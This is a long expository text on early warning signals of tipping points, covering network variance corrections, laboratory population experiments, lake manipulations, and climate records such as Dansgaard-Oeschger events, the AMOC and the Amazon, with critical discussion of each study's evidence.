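In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) tested this correction on 40 networks, 34 of them based on real ones. They simulated four models covering ecology, epidemics and genes on them, and approached the threshold in ten ways. Each node's baseline was its average over the first five values of the control parameter, far from the threshold.

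The corrected variance rose increasingly steeply before tipping in at least 85% of the networks for eight of the ten approaches, and in at least 60% for the other two. The uncorrected variance rose this way in at most 20% of networks when the links gradually weakened. Using a random fifth of the nodes worked nearly as well as using all of them, and no rule for choosing nodes was clearly better than choosing at random. For nodes measured in different units, Bandara and colleagues suggest also trying to divide by the baseline, though this becomes unstable when a baseline is close to zero.

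All of these simulations ended in tipping, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. One is needed because the corrected variance can rise even without random fluctuations or a threshold, as it did in the pond example. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points on complex networks* (Masuda, 2026) splits the expected variance between nodes into two parts, one from differences in their resting states and one from random fluctuations. Subtracting baselines removes the original differences and leaves the fluctuations, but new differences arise as conditions change because some resting states move further than others.

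Masuda also shows that measuring more nodes does little to reduce the error near a threshold, where the nodes move together along the slow direction. The standard deviation of the variance between nodes approaches √2 times its average, regardless of the number of nodes. A warning based mainly on fluctuations would therefore vary widely from one snapshot to the next.

The steady rises in the simulations suggest that the warning came mostly from uneven shifts in the resting states, particularly since three of the four models had very weak noise. This would explain why a fifth of the nodes was enough. It would also explain why a single node's variance over time did worse even with 200 measurements, since it ignores shifts in the node's average.

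Shifts in the resting state can still be informative. Near a fold, the resting state moves by 1/k for each unit of change in the control parameter, where k is the recovery rate, so it moves faster as recovery slows. But these shifts measure sensitivity to changing conditions, which can also increase before a harmless change.

Masuda's theory also identifies networks in which the variance between nodes gives little warning. If all nodes are alike and have the same number of links, the slow direction can move them all equally, so subtracting their average removes the growing fluctuation completely. Skewness and other measures of the pattern between nodes cannot replace the variance, because whether they rise or fall depends on the network. The average of all the nodes does fluctuate more as the threshold approaches, but detecting this again requires a long record.

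## Experiments on laboratory populations and a whole lake

Records of past collapses rarely show what caused them, or what would have happened if conditions had stayed the same. Researchers can answer both questions by worsening conditions for some populations and keeping them constant for others. If recovery slows only in the first group, the worsening conditions are the likely cause. The physicist Jeff Gore, whose laboratory ran one of these experiments, told MIT News that tipping points are a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but one that is very hard to prove.

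### Water fleas on shrinking rations

Water fleas are tiny crustaceans that feed on algae. Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gave some laboratory populations less and less food until they died out, and gave others a constant supply. A population can't persist once food is so scarce that deaths outnumber births even when the population is sparse. This threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, as in extinction under steady grazing. Drake and Griffen estimated that the populations with declining food crossed it about 17 weeks after the decline began.

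Four indicators gave evidence of the approaching bifurcation as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before it occurred. Two scores that combined several indicators improved the predictions.

A lead of 110 days is surprisingly long, because it means the earliest signals appeared less than two weeks into the 17 weeks (119 days) of falling food. If the recovery rate fell steadily to zero over the 17 weeks, it had fallen by less than a tenth by then, and the variance should have risen by less than a tenth, which is very hard to detect. The earliest signals may have had another cause, such as an immediate effect of the smaller rations on births, so the later ones are better evidence of slowing.

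Drake and Griffen needed the populations on constant food as a baseline, because the others had gone through temporary swings before their food began to decline, and these swings otherwise obscured the signals. Comparing many populations also helped. When Boettiger and Hastings analyzed a 16-point record from a single water flea population in this experiment, they found the variance trend little better than chance.

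### Yeast near a measured fold

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that the water fleas probably died out gradually, and that nobody had located their threshold by direct experiment. So they measured where a fold was before looking for warnings of it.

The researchers used yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell can also use sugar that its neighbours release. Cells grow about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day, they moved a small part of each culture to fresh medium and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750, so the population had to double about nine and a half times a day to keep its size. Dense populations managed this, but sparse ones died out.

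Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities. The density at which the survivors settled is the bottom of the bowl, and the starting density that separated survivors from cultures that collapsed is the top of the ridge. They repeated this at eight dilution factors. At 250, every culture survived. Between 500 and 1,600, whether a culture survived depended on its starting density, and the two densities moved closer together as the dilution factor rose. Above 1,600, every culture collapsed.

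They then tested how well the populations withstood a shock by adding 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher dilution factors died out. The researchers could therefore measure how close the ridge was without inferring it from slow recovery.

To look for warning signals, they let at least 46 populations settle at each dilution factor and tracked them for five days. The standard deviation of population density began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the fold, and eventually more than doubled. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time, increased from less than two days to more than a week, mostly at dilution factors above 1,200. For daily measurements, this means the lag-1 autocorrelation rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87.

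By Held and Kleinen's rule, estimating a recovery time of seven days from a single population would take 350 days of data. Five days were enough here because 46 populations gave 184 pairs of successive measurements. The method works only with near-identical copies of a system, which are not available for a lake.

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) rose more than fourfold, but much of this seemingly stronger signal came from a fall in the average density. The skewness of the fluctuations did not change systematically. Simulations suggested that the sample was too small to detect a change, and that skewness should shrink near this fold, contrary to earlier theory. This is a problem for any classifier that relies on skewness to recognise a coming fold.

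Each population stayed at one dilution factor, so the experiment shows how close to the fold the signals appeared but not how many days of warning they would give.

### Disturbing a population and timing its return

Veraart and colleagues (2012) measured recovery directly instead of inferring it from fluctuations. *Recovery rates reflect distance to tipping point* (Veraart 2022) contains the data. They grew cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) in chemostats, vessels with a steady inflow of fresh medium. Cyanobacteria need light, but too much harms them. In a dense culture they shade one another. If strong light kills some, the rest lose shade and more die, so the population collapses above a critical light level.

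The researchers gradually raised the light, occasionally removing a small share of the cells and timing the regrowth. Over a wide range of light levels, the population recovered more slowly as the light approached the critical level. The autocorrelation of its ordinary fluctuations also rose. More persistent disturbances could explain the rise in autocorrelation, but they could not easily explain the slower regrowth after the researchers removed cells.

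*Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* later reported hysteresis between alternative stable states in light-stressed cyanobacteria, as expected if the collapse is a fold.

The deliberate push has to be small. In the normal form of the fold at μ = 0.04, the ridge is 0.4 units from the stable state, and a tiny disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in 2.5 time units. A push of 0.3 towards the ridge takes 5.2 time units to shrink by the same proportion, while an equal push away from the ridge takes only 1.7. If researchers varied the size or direction of the push between tests, they could see a trend in recovery times even if the system had not changed. Close to the threshold, the push could also cause a collapse.

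Large disturbances can still be informative if researchers follow the whole recovery. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports such recoveries in yeast at dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, with seven replicates at each. These populations were past the tipping point, in the collapsed state, and the researchers approached the threshold from that side by improving conditions. Recovery slowed as the dilution factor fell, and was slowest as the density passed about 39,000 cells per microlitre. The method predicted that slightly less dilution would produce a new stable state at about that density or above. Populations linger there for the same reason that a lake lingers after crossing a fold.

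Ecologists have also measured recovery times in the field, where tides set the level of stress. *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass* describes an experiment on tidal flats in Mauritania, in which researchers cleared patches of seagrass at two heights on the shore. Recovery was six times slower in the high zone, where the plants dry out more. Even nine-square-metre patches in the low zone recovered faster than one-square-metre patches in the high zone. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* combines aerial images of European marshes with transplant experiments in Europe and North America, and finds slower recovery where flooding is heavier. It favours direct measurements of recovery over variance and autocorrelation.

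These studies show that researchers can time recovery outside a laboratory, but they are weaker evidence of an approaching tipping point. Plants usually regrow more slowly in harsh conditions whether or not a threshold is near. The high and low zones also differ in ways other than dryness. In the seagrass study, the density of the biofilm on the mud and the build-up of sediment best explained how quickly the plants returned.

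### Rotifers in copper-polluted water

Wissel's early experiments on return times used rotifers. Sommer, van Benthem and colleagues (2016), in *Are generic early-warning signals reliable indicators of population collapse in rotifers?*, tested statistical indicators on rotifers and found none that was both early and reliable. They hatched nine clones from eggs in the sediment of Lake Orta, an Italian lake with a history of copper pollution. They kept one population of each clone in clean water and another in water with copper, raising the copper concentration by 2 micrograms per litre every second day. The populations exposed to copper began to decline on about day 30, which the researchers took as the bifurcation, and later died out.

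| Indicator | Change expected before collapse | In polluted water, before day 30 | In clean water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Rise | No significant change | No significant change |
| Return rate | Fall | No significant change | No significant change |
| Standard deviation | Rise | Rose in the first week, then levelled off | Rose in the first week, then levelled off |
| Coefficient of variation | Rise | Fell until about day 29, then began to rise | Fell |
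| Skewness | Fall below zero | Fell from positive values to about zero | Fell from positive values to about zero |
| Kurtosis (the weight of extreme values) | Rise | No significant change | No significant change |

The standard deviation gave a correct signal in the polluted populations and a false alarm in the others at the same time, probably because all the populations were still settling down. An observer who saw only the polluted populations would have counted this as a success. The coefficient of variation gave no false alarm, but it began to rise only when the populations were about to decline. It rose because the average density was falling while the standard deviation stayed about the same, so the rise was not a sign of slowing.

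Sommer and colleagues consider several explanations. Copper did little harm until its concentration passed 25 micrograms per litre, on about day 25, so slowing had less than a week to develop. They estimated densities from 4% of the water, whereas Drake and Griffen had counted every water flea. The total count may also have hidden a signal in one life stage, as in the fish-like model of Boerlijst and colleagues. Or the populations may have followed a shrinking limit on their size without crossing a bifurcation. The researchers doubt that too few sampling dates were the cause, because Drake and Griffen had about as many.

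The number of populations may matter more. With nine populations, the estimated variance on any one date has an error of almost 50%, compared with about 20% for 46. Some clones may also have been denser than others throughout, which would keep the correlation between successive dates high however fast each population recovered. That correlation was high from the start.

The result therefore doesn't show whether recovery failed to slow or the indicators missed the slowing. Timing the recovery from a small, deliberate disturbance could have shown which. The result still counts as a failure for monitoring, because surveys of wild populations also usually rely on partial counts, and pollution does not always rise slowly enough for a warning.

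### Predators in Peter Lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan were once two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake. A dike built for lake experiments now separates them. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019) explain in *Time scale of resilience loss* that Paul Lake is the reference lake because its water flows into Peter Lake. Anything researchers add to Peter Lake is therefore unlikely to reach Paul Lake.

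Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake over three years, while monitoring it and a second lake. At first, small fish dominated Peter Lake and ate many of the tiny animals that graze on algae. Bass eat small fish, and more young bass survive when there are fewer small fish, so past a certain point the bass can take over without more being added. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

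Changes in the weather can imitate slowing, and no statistical correction fully solves this problem. Comparison with Paul Lake helps because the two neighbouring lakes have almost the same weather. A rise in the warning signs in only one of them therefore needs another explanation, and the bass are the obvious candidate.

The evidence is weaker than in the yeast experiment. There was only one lake of each kind, so some other event in Peter Lake could have contributed. Dai and colleagues also note that the fold in this lake came from models, whereas they mapped the one in yeast by experiment. The lead time of more than a year runs to the end of the transition, so the warning before the threshold itself must have been shorter.

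### Stopping an algal bloom

In later experiments, the researchers fertilised lakes with phosphorus and nitrogen to cause blooms of cyanobacteria, while sensors recorded pigments, oxygen and acidity every five minutes. In one experiment, they calculated standard deviation and autocorrelation over 28-day windows, and counted a detection when an indicator rose more than two standard deviations above its value in the reference lake. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) summarises six such enrichments. Five led to blooms, and at least one indicator gave a warning before the peak in all but one case. These results are encouraging, but a warning from at least one indicator is more likely when several are used, and algae may already be multiplying fast before the peak.

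In 2015, the team tried to act on a warning. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), led by Michael Pace, compares Peter Lake, which the team fertilised gradually, with an unfertilised reference lake and a lake that they fertilised continuously. The team decided in advance how far the indicators had to rise before they would stop fertilising Peter Lake. Batt and colleagues report that its fertilisation lasted from 1 June to 29 June, when the indicators gave a warning.

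The algae in Peter Lake declined quickly, and conditions came to resemble those in the unfertilised lake. A large bloom formed in the lake that kept receiving nutrients, according to the University of Virginia. Pace put the warning's lead time at more than two weeks, and Carpenter gave a range of two to about six weeks in WisContext's *Study Shows Possible Way To Head Off Algal Blooms* (2016).

This is a much better test of prediction than most because the team set the limits beforehand, so they could not adjust the window or choose the best indicator after seeing the outcome. But the trial had no comparison lake in which they stopped adding nutrients at an arbitrary time, without a warning. Algae usually decline when their nutrients run out, so the recovery does not by itself show that the warning came at the right moment. A rule such as "stop after four weeks" might have worked just as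 well.

The lake also recovered more easily than the clear lake that turns turbid through a fold. Batt and colleagues compare the bloom to a Hopf bifurcation, in which algae and the animals that graze on them begin to oscillate. They contrast it with a model of a deep lake that crosses a fold. In that model, phosphorus in the water jumps to a high level when the yearly input passes about 1.00 grams per square metre, and returns to a low level only after the input falls below about 0.52.

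Two further analyses of fertilised lakes suggest that the signal does not depend on one way of measuring it. Batt and colleagues repeated the autocorrelation analysis of the 2015 data at different time scales, and the difference between Peter Lake and Paul Lake rose sharply at each one. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, measured differences from place to place within a fertilised lake. Variance and spatial autocorrelation signalled a coming bloom there, even though water movements tend to even out such differences. The reference lake showed no discernible change.

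Pace cautions in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that the approach works only if managers can cut nutrients quickly or treat the algae, and that reducing nutrients from the start would be better. The researchers could stop adding fertiliser on the day of the warning, but two weeks' notice may be far too short where nutrients come from many farms.

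### Other stressors and other measures

All these researchers chose a stressor that they had reason to think could cause a large change, and measured variables that they expected to respond. Someone responsible for an ordinary lake may not know whether fertiliser, warming or an invasive species is the main danger, where the threshold is, or what to measure. There is also seldom a similar lake nearby to serve as a reference, as Paul Lake did. Because experimenters decide how many populations to push towards collapse, their results cannot show how often an alarm in an unmanipulated lake would be correct.

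Even within one species, the signal can depend on the stressor. Gore's laboratory later subjected yeast to two slowly worsening conditions, a rising death rate and a falling nutrient supply. The coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation rose before both collapses, but the indicators did not perform equally well. One stressor may slow recovery a great deal while the population is still far above the size below which it collapses, whereas another may bring the population close to that threshold with much less slowing.

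Population size may not be the best thing to measure, either. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* (Cerini, 2025) describes an experiment on *Paramecium*, a single-celled freshwater organism. In polluted cultures, behaviour changed two generations before abundance fell, while the standard indicators of abundance gave only about one generation's warning. The same sequence did not appear when predators were the stressor, so an observer who relied on early changes in behaviour would need to know which threat the population faced.

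## Climate records, ancient and modern

Climate scientists have no control to compare the Earth with, unlike the lake experimenters, who had Paul Lake. They can study abrupt shifts in the distant past, where they know the outcome but have only sparse, indirect records. They can also study today's oceans and forests, where the measurements are better but go back 150 years at most, and nobody knows whether a shift is coming.

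### Eight ancient shifts

Before 2008, researchers had found significant slowing ahead of climate shifts only in models. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) looked for slowing before eight real shifts: the end of the "greenhouse" Earth about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed; the ends of four glaciations; two abrupt changes around the close of the last ice age; and North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago. The team tracked the lag-1 autocorrelation of each detrended record up to the shift.

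Autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts, with Kendall's τ ranging from 0.17 to 0.83. But after comparing the records with surrogate series, Dakos and colleagues accepted that about half of these trends may be due to chance. The three convincing cases, which also had the most detailed records, were the end of the greenhouse Earth, the end of the last glaciation and the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell about 12,000 years ago. Even so, the autocorrelation before the end of the Younger Dryas rose only from about 0.96 to 0.97, which means recovery took roughly a quarter to a third longer.

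The North African record had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart. Its autocorrelation was rising but negative, so neighbouring values did not show the strong resemblance that slow recovery produces. A more detailed sediment core later gave a different kind of signal. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports that the climate began to flicker more than a thousand years before the drying, with extreme events that lasted 20 to 80 years. Events this short could fall entirely between two points in the record that Dakos and colleagues used.

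Dakos and colleagues combined the p-values from all eight cases and found a probability of 0.003 that chance alone would produce the whole set of trends. This calculation compares the records with random series that need not end in a shift. All eight records do end in one, and Boettiger and Hastings later showed that variance and autocorrelation also tend to rise before chance jumps, so a fairer comparison would use random series that end in such jumps. Dakos and colleagues also ran their analysis on three climate models pushed slowly across a known threshold, and autocorrelation rose much as it had in the geological records. An approaching threshold could therefore have produced the trends in the records, although other causes could have too.

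Scheffer explained in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008) that slowing shows a system is heading for a critical point, but that it is hard in practice to tell how close that point is. The paper also warned that atmospheric carbon is now rising fast compared with how quickly ice caps and ocean heat change, so these may show no detectable slowing within a century.

### The rapid warmings of the last ice age

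Most ancient climate shifts happened only once, so there are no repeats to average over. The Dansgaard-Oeschger events are an exception. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades, then cooled again over centuries or millennia. Ice cores record these warmings as jumps in the ratio of two oxygen isotopes, a rough guide to temperature. Researchers usually study 17 of them, including the final warming that ended the Younger Dryas. Many think the Atlantic overturning circulation switched from a weak to a strong state during each warming, but the cause is still disputed.

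Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, calculated the variance and autocorrelation before each warming in a core from northern Greenland, and found no significant joint rise before any of them. They concluded that the warmings were noise-induced, and that early warning of them "might be wishful thinking". The gaps between warmings fit this view, because they follow the distribution expected of random events whose timing does not depend on when the last one occurred.

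They also criticised the 2008 study for relying on autocorrelation alone. Slower recovery raises both autocorrelation and variance, so autocorrelation could rise alone only if the noise weakened at exactly the rate needed to hold the variance constant. In their simulations of an approaching fold, the rise in variance was easier to detect than the rise in autocorrelation, which makes its absence from the ice core more telling.

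Still, a missing signal is weak evidence against a bifurcation, because a fast part of the climate might have lost stability while slower fluctuations in the record hid the signal. Rypdal proposed this in 2016, and Boers tested it in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record* (2018). Boers resampled the core at five-year steps, removed all fluctuations slower than a century and looked for trends in 200-year windows. Variance rose significantly before 12 of the 17 warmings, autocorrelation before seven, and both before six. The signals were clearest in fluctuations lasting 10 to 50 years. Ocean circulation alone seems too slow to produce these, so Boers suggested that something faster lost stability and the circulation responded.

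There were already reasons for doubt. The dust record from the same core largely tracks the oxygen isotopes, but it contained far fewer signals, no more than chance would produce. Boers also wrote that the signals had little predictive power, because a forecast based on them would include many false alarms and no lead time.

Seven years later, Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025) repeated the analysis in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, changing one step at a time. The table gives the number of warmings, out of 17, that followed a significant rise.

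| Version of the analysis | Variance | Autocorrelation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2018 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Repeated, with a calculation error corrected | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| With a new significance test | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| With new indicator settings and data processing as well | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Nearly all of the drop came from a change in the significance test. The 2018 study had randomised the already calculated curves of variance and autocorrelation to see how often a trend would arise by chance. Hummel and colleagues instead randomised the ice-core data and recalculated the indicators from each artificial record, so that real and artificial data went through the same procedure.

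At a 5% significance level, four or more false signals among 17 warmings would occur less than 1% of the time, so the rises in variance are probably not all due to chance. Two or more false signals would occur about one time in five, so the rises in autocorrelation could easily be due to chance. Rising variance without slower recovery suggests stronger disturbances, or changes in how the snow recorded the climate, rather than an approaching bifurcation.

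Other cores add to the doubt. Hummel and colleagues compared six records from four sites and found no warming preceded by the same significant signal in all six. Two of the records come from sites only 28 kilometres apart and have the same 20-year resolution, yet one showed a significant rise in autocorrelation before four warmings and the other before none. Both sites went through the same warmings, so much of the difference must come from local conditions, gaps in the data or the way laboratories processed the ice.

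Hummel and colleagues do not conclude that the warmings were noise-induced, because a real signal may be present in one core and lost in another. They also cite a 2024 study by Mitsui and Boers that found consistent signals in three cores before the coolings that ended each warm period. Those coolings are closer to what people fear today, since the Atlantic circulation is now in its strong state. They were also more gradual than the warmings, which should make critical slowing down easier to detect.

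### Has the Atlantic circulation lost stability?

Instruments have measured the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. For earlier decades, researchers estimate it from "fingerprints", patterns of sea temperature or salinity that vary with the circulation in climate models. The usual fingerprint is the temperature of the ocean south of Greenland compared with the global average, because a weaker circulation brings less heat there.

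Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, analysed eight such indices, four based on temperature since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. Besides variance and autocorrelation, Boers estimated the restoring rate (the negative of the recovery rate), using a method that allows the persistence of the noise to change over time. Almost all the trends were significant and indicated declining stability. The restoring rate rose over a century from near −1 to near 0, the value at which the bifurcation occurs. Boers concluded that the circulation may have lost almost all its stability and could be close to a collapse.

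The eight indices agree well, but they overlap. One temperature index is another with a known ocean cycle removed, and one salinity index covers part of the region that another covers. Their agreement is good evidence that something in the North Atlantic has changed. *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (Boers, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work, which found that the signals remain when researchers allow for errors in the datasets and for changes in where ships took measurements.

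It is less certain that the indices reflect the stability of the circulation itself. Boers checked 15 climate models over the same period. The simulated circulation lost stability significantly in six, and the simulated temperature index did so in three, but no model showed both. If the two were unrelated, about one model would show both by coincidence, so finding none isn't remarkable. But the result doesn't support the idea that a loss of stability in the index reveals one in the circulation. Boers concludes instead that current models make the circulation too stable. Independent evidence supports this conclusion, and both explanations may be partly right.

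The record is also short. Boers and colleagues put the timescale of the circulation at decades to a century. If recovery took 30 years, a 150-year record would span five recovery times. That is enough to estimate the variance once, with an error of about 60%, but far too little to establish a trend. The significant trends in the indices must therefore come largely from faster fluctuations of the sea surface. Boers and colleagues argue that close to a critical point, slowing is likely to appear in many different measurements of a system. That is reasonable, but because the argument assumes the system is close to a critical point, it offers little help in determining whether the circulation is.

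Simulated collapses suggest how much data a warning requires. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a full climate model until the circulation shut down. Variance and autocorrelation gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and their significance depended on latitude. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in another complex model and found that the standard indicators gave different results depending on the period analysed.

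Readers could easily mistake these studies for a forecast. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, describe the 2021 paper as a robust empirical warning that a collapse "could be imminent", although they add that its timing is uncertain. Boers was more cautious when the paper appeared, and called for researchers to reconcile models with the observations to learn how close the threshold is (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Major Atlantic ocean current system might be approaching critical threshold*). In November 2025, Smolders, Van Westen and Dijkstra (2025) wrote in *Optimal Observation Locations for Early Warning of the Onset of an AMOC* that the distance to a possible tipping point "remains unknown".

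Some researchers have recently looked for physical changes instead of slower recovery. In the 2024 simulation, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before the collapse. Estimates suggest that this transport is moving in the same direction in the real ocean. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another sign, found in a detailed ocean model. A few decades before the simulated collapse, the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast, jumped 219 kilometres north within two years. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream there has drifted north since 1993 but has not jumped.

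These signs have an advantage over variance and autocorrelation because a mechanism connects them to the circulation. However, they depend much more on the models being right, and critical slowing down was originally appealing because it did not depend on accurate models.

### Putting a date on the collapse

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen went further in 2023 and estimated when the circulation would collapse. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* uses one fingerprint, the temperature south of Greenland minus twice the global average change, for each month from 1870 to 2020. It puts the collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. (The publisher's news release, Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, gave 2025 to 2095, the range that became widely known.)

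Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen model the fingerprint as a system near a fold, with white noise of constant strength. They assume that the control parameter is constant at first, then moves towards the threshold at a steady speed, but they do not need to identify it. They use the fingerprint's average, variance and autocorrelation to infer how far the system has moved, then extrapolate that movement to the threshold.

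They give reasons for these choices. In several ocean and climate models, the circulation weakens along the square-root curve of a fold as fresh water increases, even quite far from the threshold. The logarithm of carbon dioxide, which largely determines its warming effect, has also risen almost steadily in the industrial period. The model fits the fingerprint closely, but it could still give the wrong tipping date, because that date depends on how the curve continues beyond the observations.

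The estimated tipping date is sensitive to small errors in the recovery rate and to assumptions about how the rate will fall. Suppose the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.71 in 100 years. Before a fold with steadily changing conditions, the square of the rate falls linearly, in this case from 1 to 0.5, so it reaches zero in another 100 years. If the true present rate is 10% lower, only about 70 years remain, and if it is 10% higher, about 150 years remain. If the system is approaching a transcritical bifurcation, the rate itself falls linearly and reaches zero in about 240 years. If the system is responding to a change that will level off, the rate may never reach zero.

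Chance jumps add more uncertainty. In the best fit, the approach to the threshold takes 133 years. A 50-year window can detect the rise in variance with 95% confidence from about 59 years before the threshold. From about 20 years before it, the average wait for a chance collapse is shorter than the window, so the warning would be useful for about four decades. The result also lags, since a 50-year window ending in 2020 is centred on 1995.

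The confidence interval covers only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the circulation has no fold, that the fingerprint follows something else, or that conditions approach the threshold unevenly. Shell records give some reason to doubt a steady approach. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* finds two separate periods of declining stability in bivalve records. These records concern the subpolar gyre, a neighbouring system of currents, but the gyre occupies the region where the temperature fingerprint is measured.

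In 2024, Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time from historical data. Boers and colleagues, who include Ben-Yami, repeat this judgement in their 2025 review and apply it to tipping elements in general. They consider the records, which cover a few centuries at most, too short and uncertain to give reliable thresholds. They still accept the evidence for declining stability. Several of them produced much of that evidence, so they have no obvious motive to play down what it can predict.

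That distinction seems right. To show that stability has declined, researchers need a trend in the recovery rate that changes in noise or measurement cannot explain. To date a collapse, they also need to know the type of bifurcation, the absolute recovery rate, the future path of the control parameter and the size of the random disturbances. Simulations by Clarke and colleagues suggest that even showing a decline in stability is hard. By their crude estimate, conditions in the Atlantic are changing at least three times too fast for the standard indicators to have skill.

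### The Amazon through changing satellites

The record for the Amazon rainforest is shorter but covers many places at once. Boulton and colleagues argued in 2022 that the forest had lost resilience since the early 2000s, meaning it recovered more slowly from disturbances. According to the review by Boers and colleagues, satellite data show widespread losses of resilience, which were faster in drier areas and nearer to human land use. One would expect the forest to be in most trouble in those places, so the pattern is evidence that the decline is real.

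Much of this evidence came from vegetation optical depth, a microwave measurement that increases with the amount of water and plant matter in the canopy. No single satellite covers the whole period well, so scientists merge data from several instruments. In 2023, Smith and colleagues warned that merging the data can itself produce signs of slowing.

Averaging data from several satellites reduces measurement error, as switching to a better instrument does, so the measured autocorrelation rises even when nothing in the forest has changed. A surrogate test cannot rule out this false alarm, because the trend in the data is real but is caused by the satellites rather than the forest.

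Checking for a rise in variance may not prevent the mistake if the newer instruments also respond more strongly to the vegetation, since that also raises the variance. A better remedy is to analyse each instrument separately. Boers and colleagues cite a comparison of four single-instrument microwave datasets and a study with a single optical instrument, and both confirmed the loss of resilience. They also found a rising restoring rate in the merged data and in two of the single-instrument records.

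The instruments are therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal. Other evidence suggests that the method can measure resilience in forests. Across vegetation worldwide, recovery rates estimated from variance and autocorrelation agree with the observed rates of recovery from large disturbances. This support is much more direct than any for the Atlantic indices.

Droughts are harder to rule out. The Amazon had two supposedly once-in-a-century droughts, in 2005 and 2010. In a record of about two decades, two long dry spells can raise both variance and autocorrelation, even if the trees recover as quickly as before. The restoring rate is meant to correct for such changes in the weather, but two droughts provide little data for that correction.

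A loss of resilience also does not show what the forest will do next. Some climate models simulate a fairly abrupt dieback, some a gradual one, and others scattered local losses. At intermediate rainfall, both rainforest and savanna can persist, so a single drought or large fire might tip an area from forest to savanna without any further decline in its stability. Where farming and logging damage the forest directly, recovery may slow for reasons unrelated to a threshold for the whole basin. Even in simulations that end in dieback, the signal may be hard to detect in advance because rainfall changes quickly and its variability changes too.

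### Slowing that spreads from one system to another

The 2025 review makes similar claims about two other parts of the climate. In central-western Greenland, variance and autocorrelation have risen in reconstructions of the ice sheet's height, and the rises match a simple model approaching a threshold. Boers and colleagues are unsure which feedback causes them. One candidate is that melting lowers the surface into warmer air, but this is very slow. In the western Amazon, monthly rainfall has become more variable and more persistent, as expected if the South American monsoon were losing the moisture that the forest returns to the air.

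They treat these four tipping elements as separate, but the elements affect each other. Meltwater from Greenland enters the Atlantic, the Atlantic influences rainfall over South America, and the rain sustains the forest. Such links can produce a false alarm. In one of their simulations, a system approaching a fold disturbs a second system that has no tipping point. As the first system slows down, the disturbances it passes on become larger and more persistent, so variance, autocorrelation and even the corrected restoring rate rise in the second. A loss of stability in the ocean could therefore make a monsoon downwind appear to be losing stability too.

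In other simulations, links between systems make predicted tipping dates unreliable. When the first system tips, it can suddenly push the second towards its own threshold, so the second reaches it earlier than the date found by extending a straight line through past data. It can also change the strength of the random disturbances acting on the second system. Stronger disturbances make that system collapse earlier without changing its autocorrelation or restoring rate.

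Because of these problems, Boers and colleagues recommend looking for warning signals only where there are already good reasons to think that a system can tip. This reduces false alarms by raising the base rate, but the evidence for a tipping point must then come from feedbacks, models and past shifts rather than from the signal itself. They think all four systems qualify, though this is more debatable for the Amazon, where the models disagree so much.

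### Sea ice that slows without collapsing

When Arctic sea ice melts, it exposes dark water that absorbs sunlight the bright ice would have reflected, which causes more melting. This feedback makes the ice look like a good candidate for a tipping point, but Wagner and Eisenman reported in 2015 that a sea-ice model can show critical slowing down even though the ice disappears without any abrupt loss.

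This can happen because recovery depends on more than the strength of the restoring feedback. Let T be the deviation of the surface temperature from its usual value, b the strength of the feedback that removes extra heat, and C the heat capacity, which is the amount of heat needed to warm the surface by one degree. Then

C · dT/dt = −b · T + noise

and the recovery rate is b/C. Open water stores much more heat than thin ice, so C rises as the ice retreats. If C doubles, recovery takes twice as long even though b has not changed. With one measurement per initial recovery time, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61, about the same as when a fold system goes from μ = 0.25 to roughly 0.06. Here no stable state is about to vanish.

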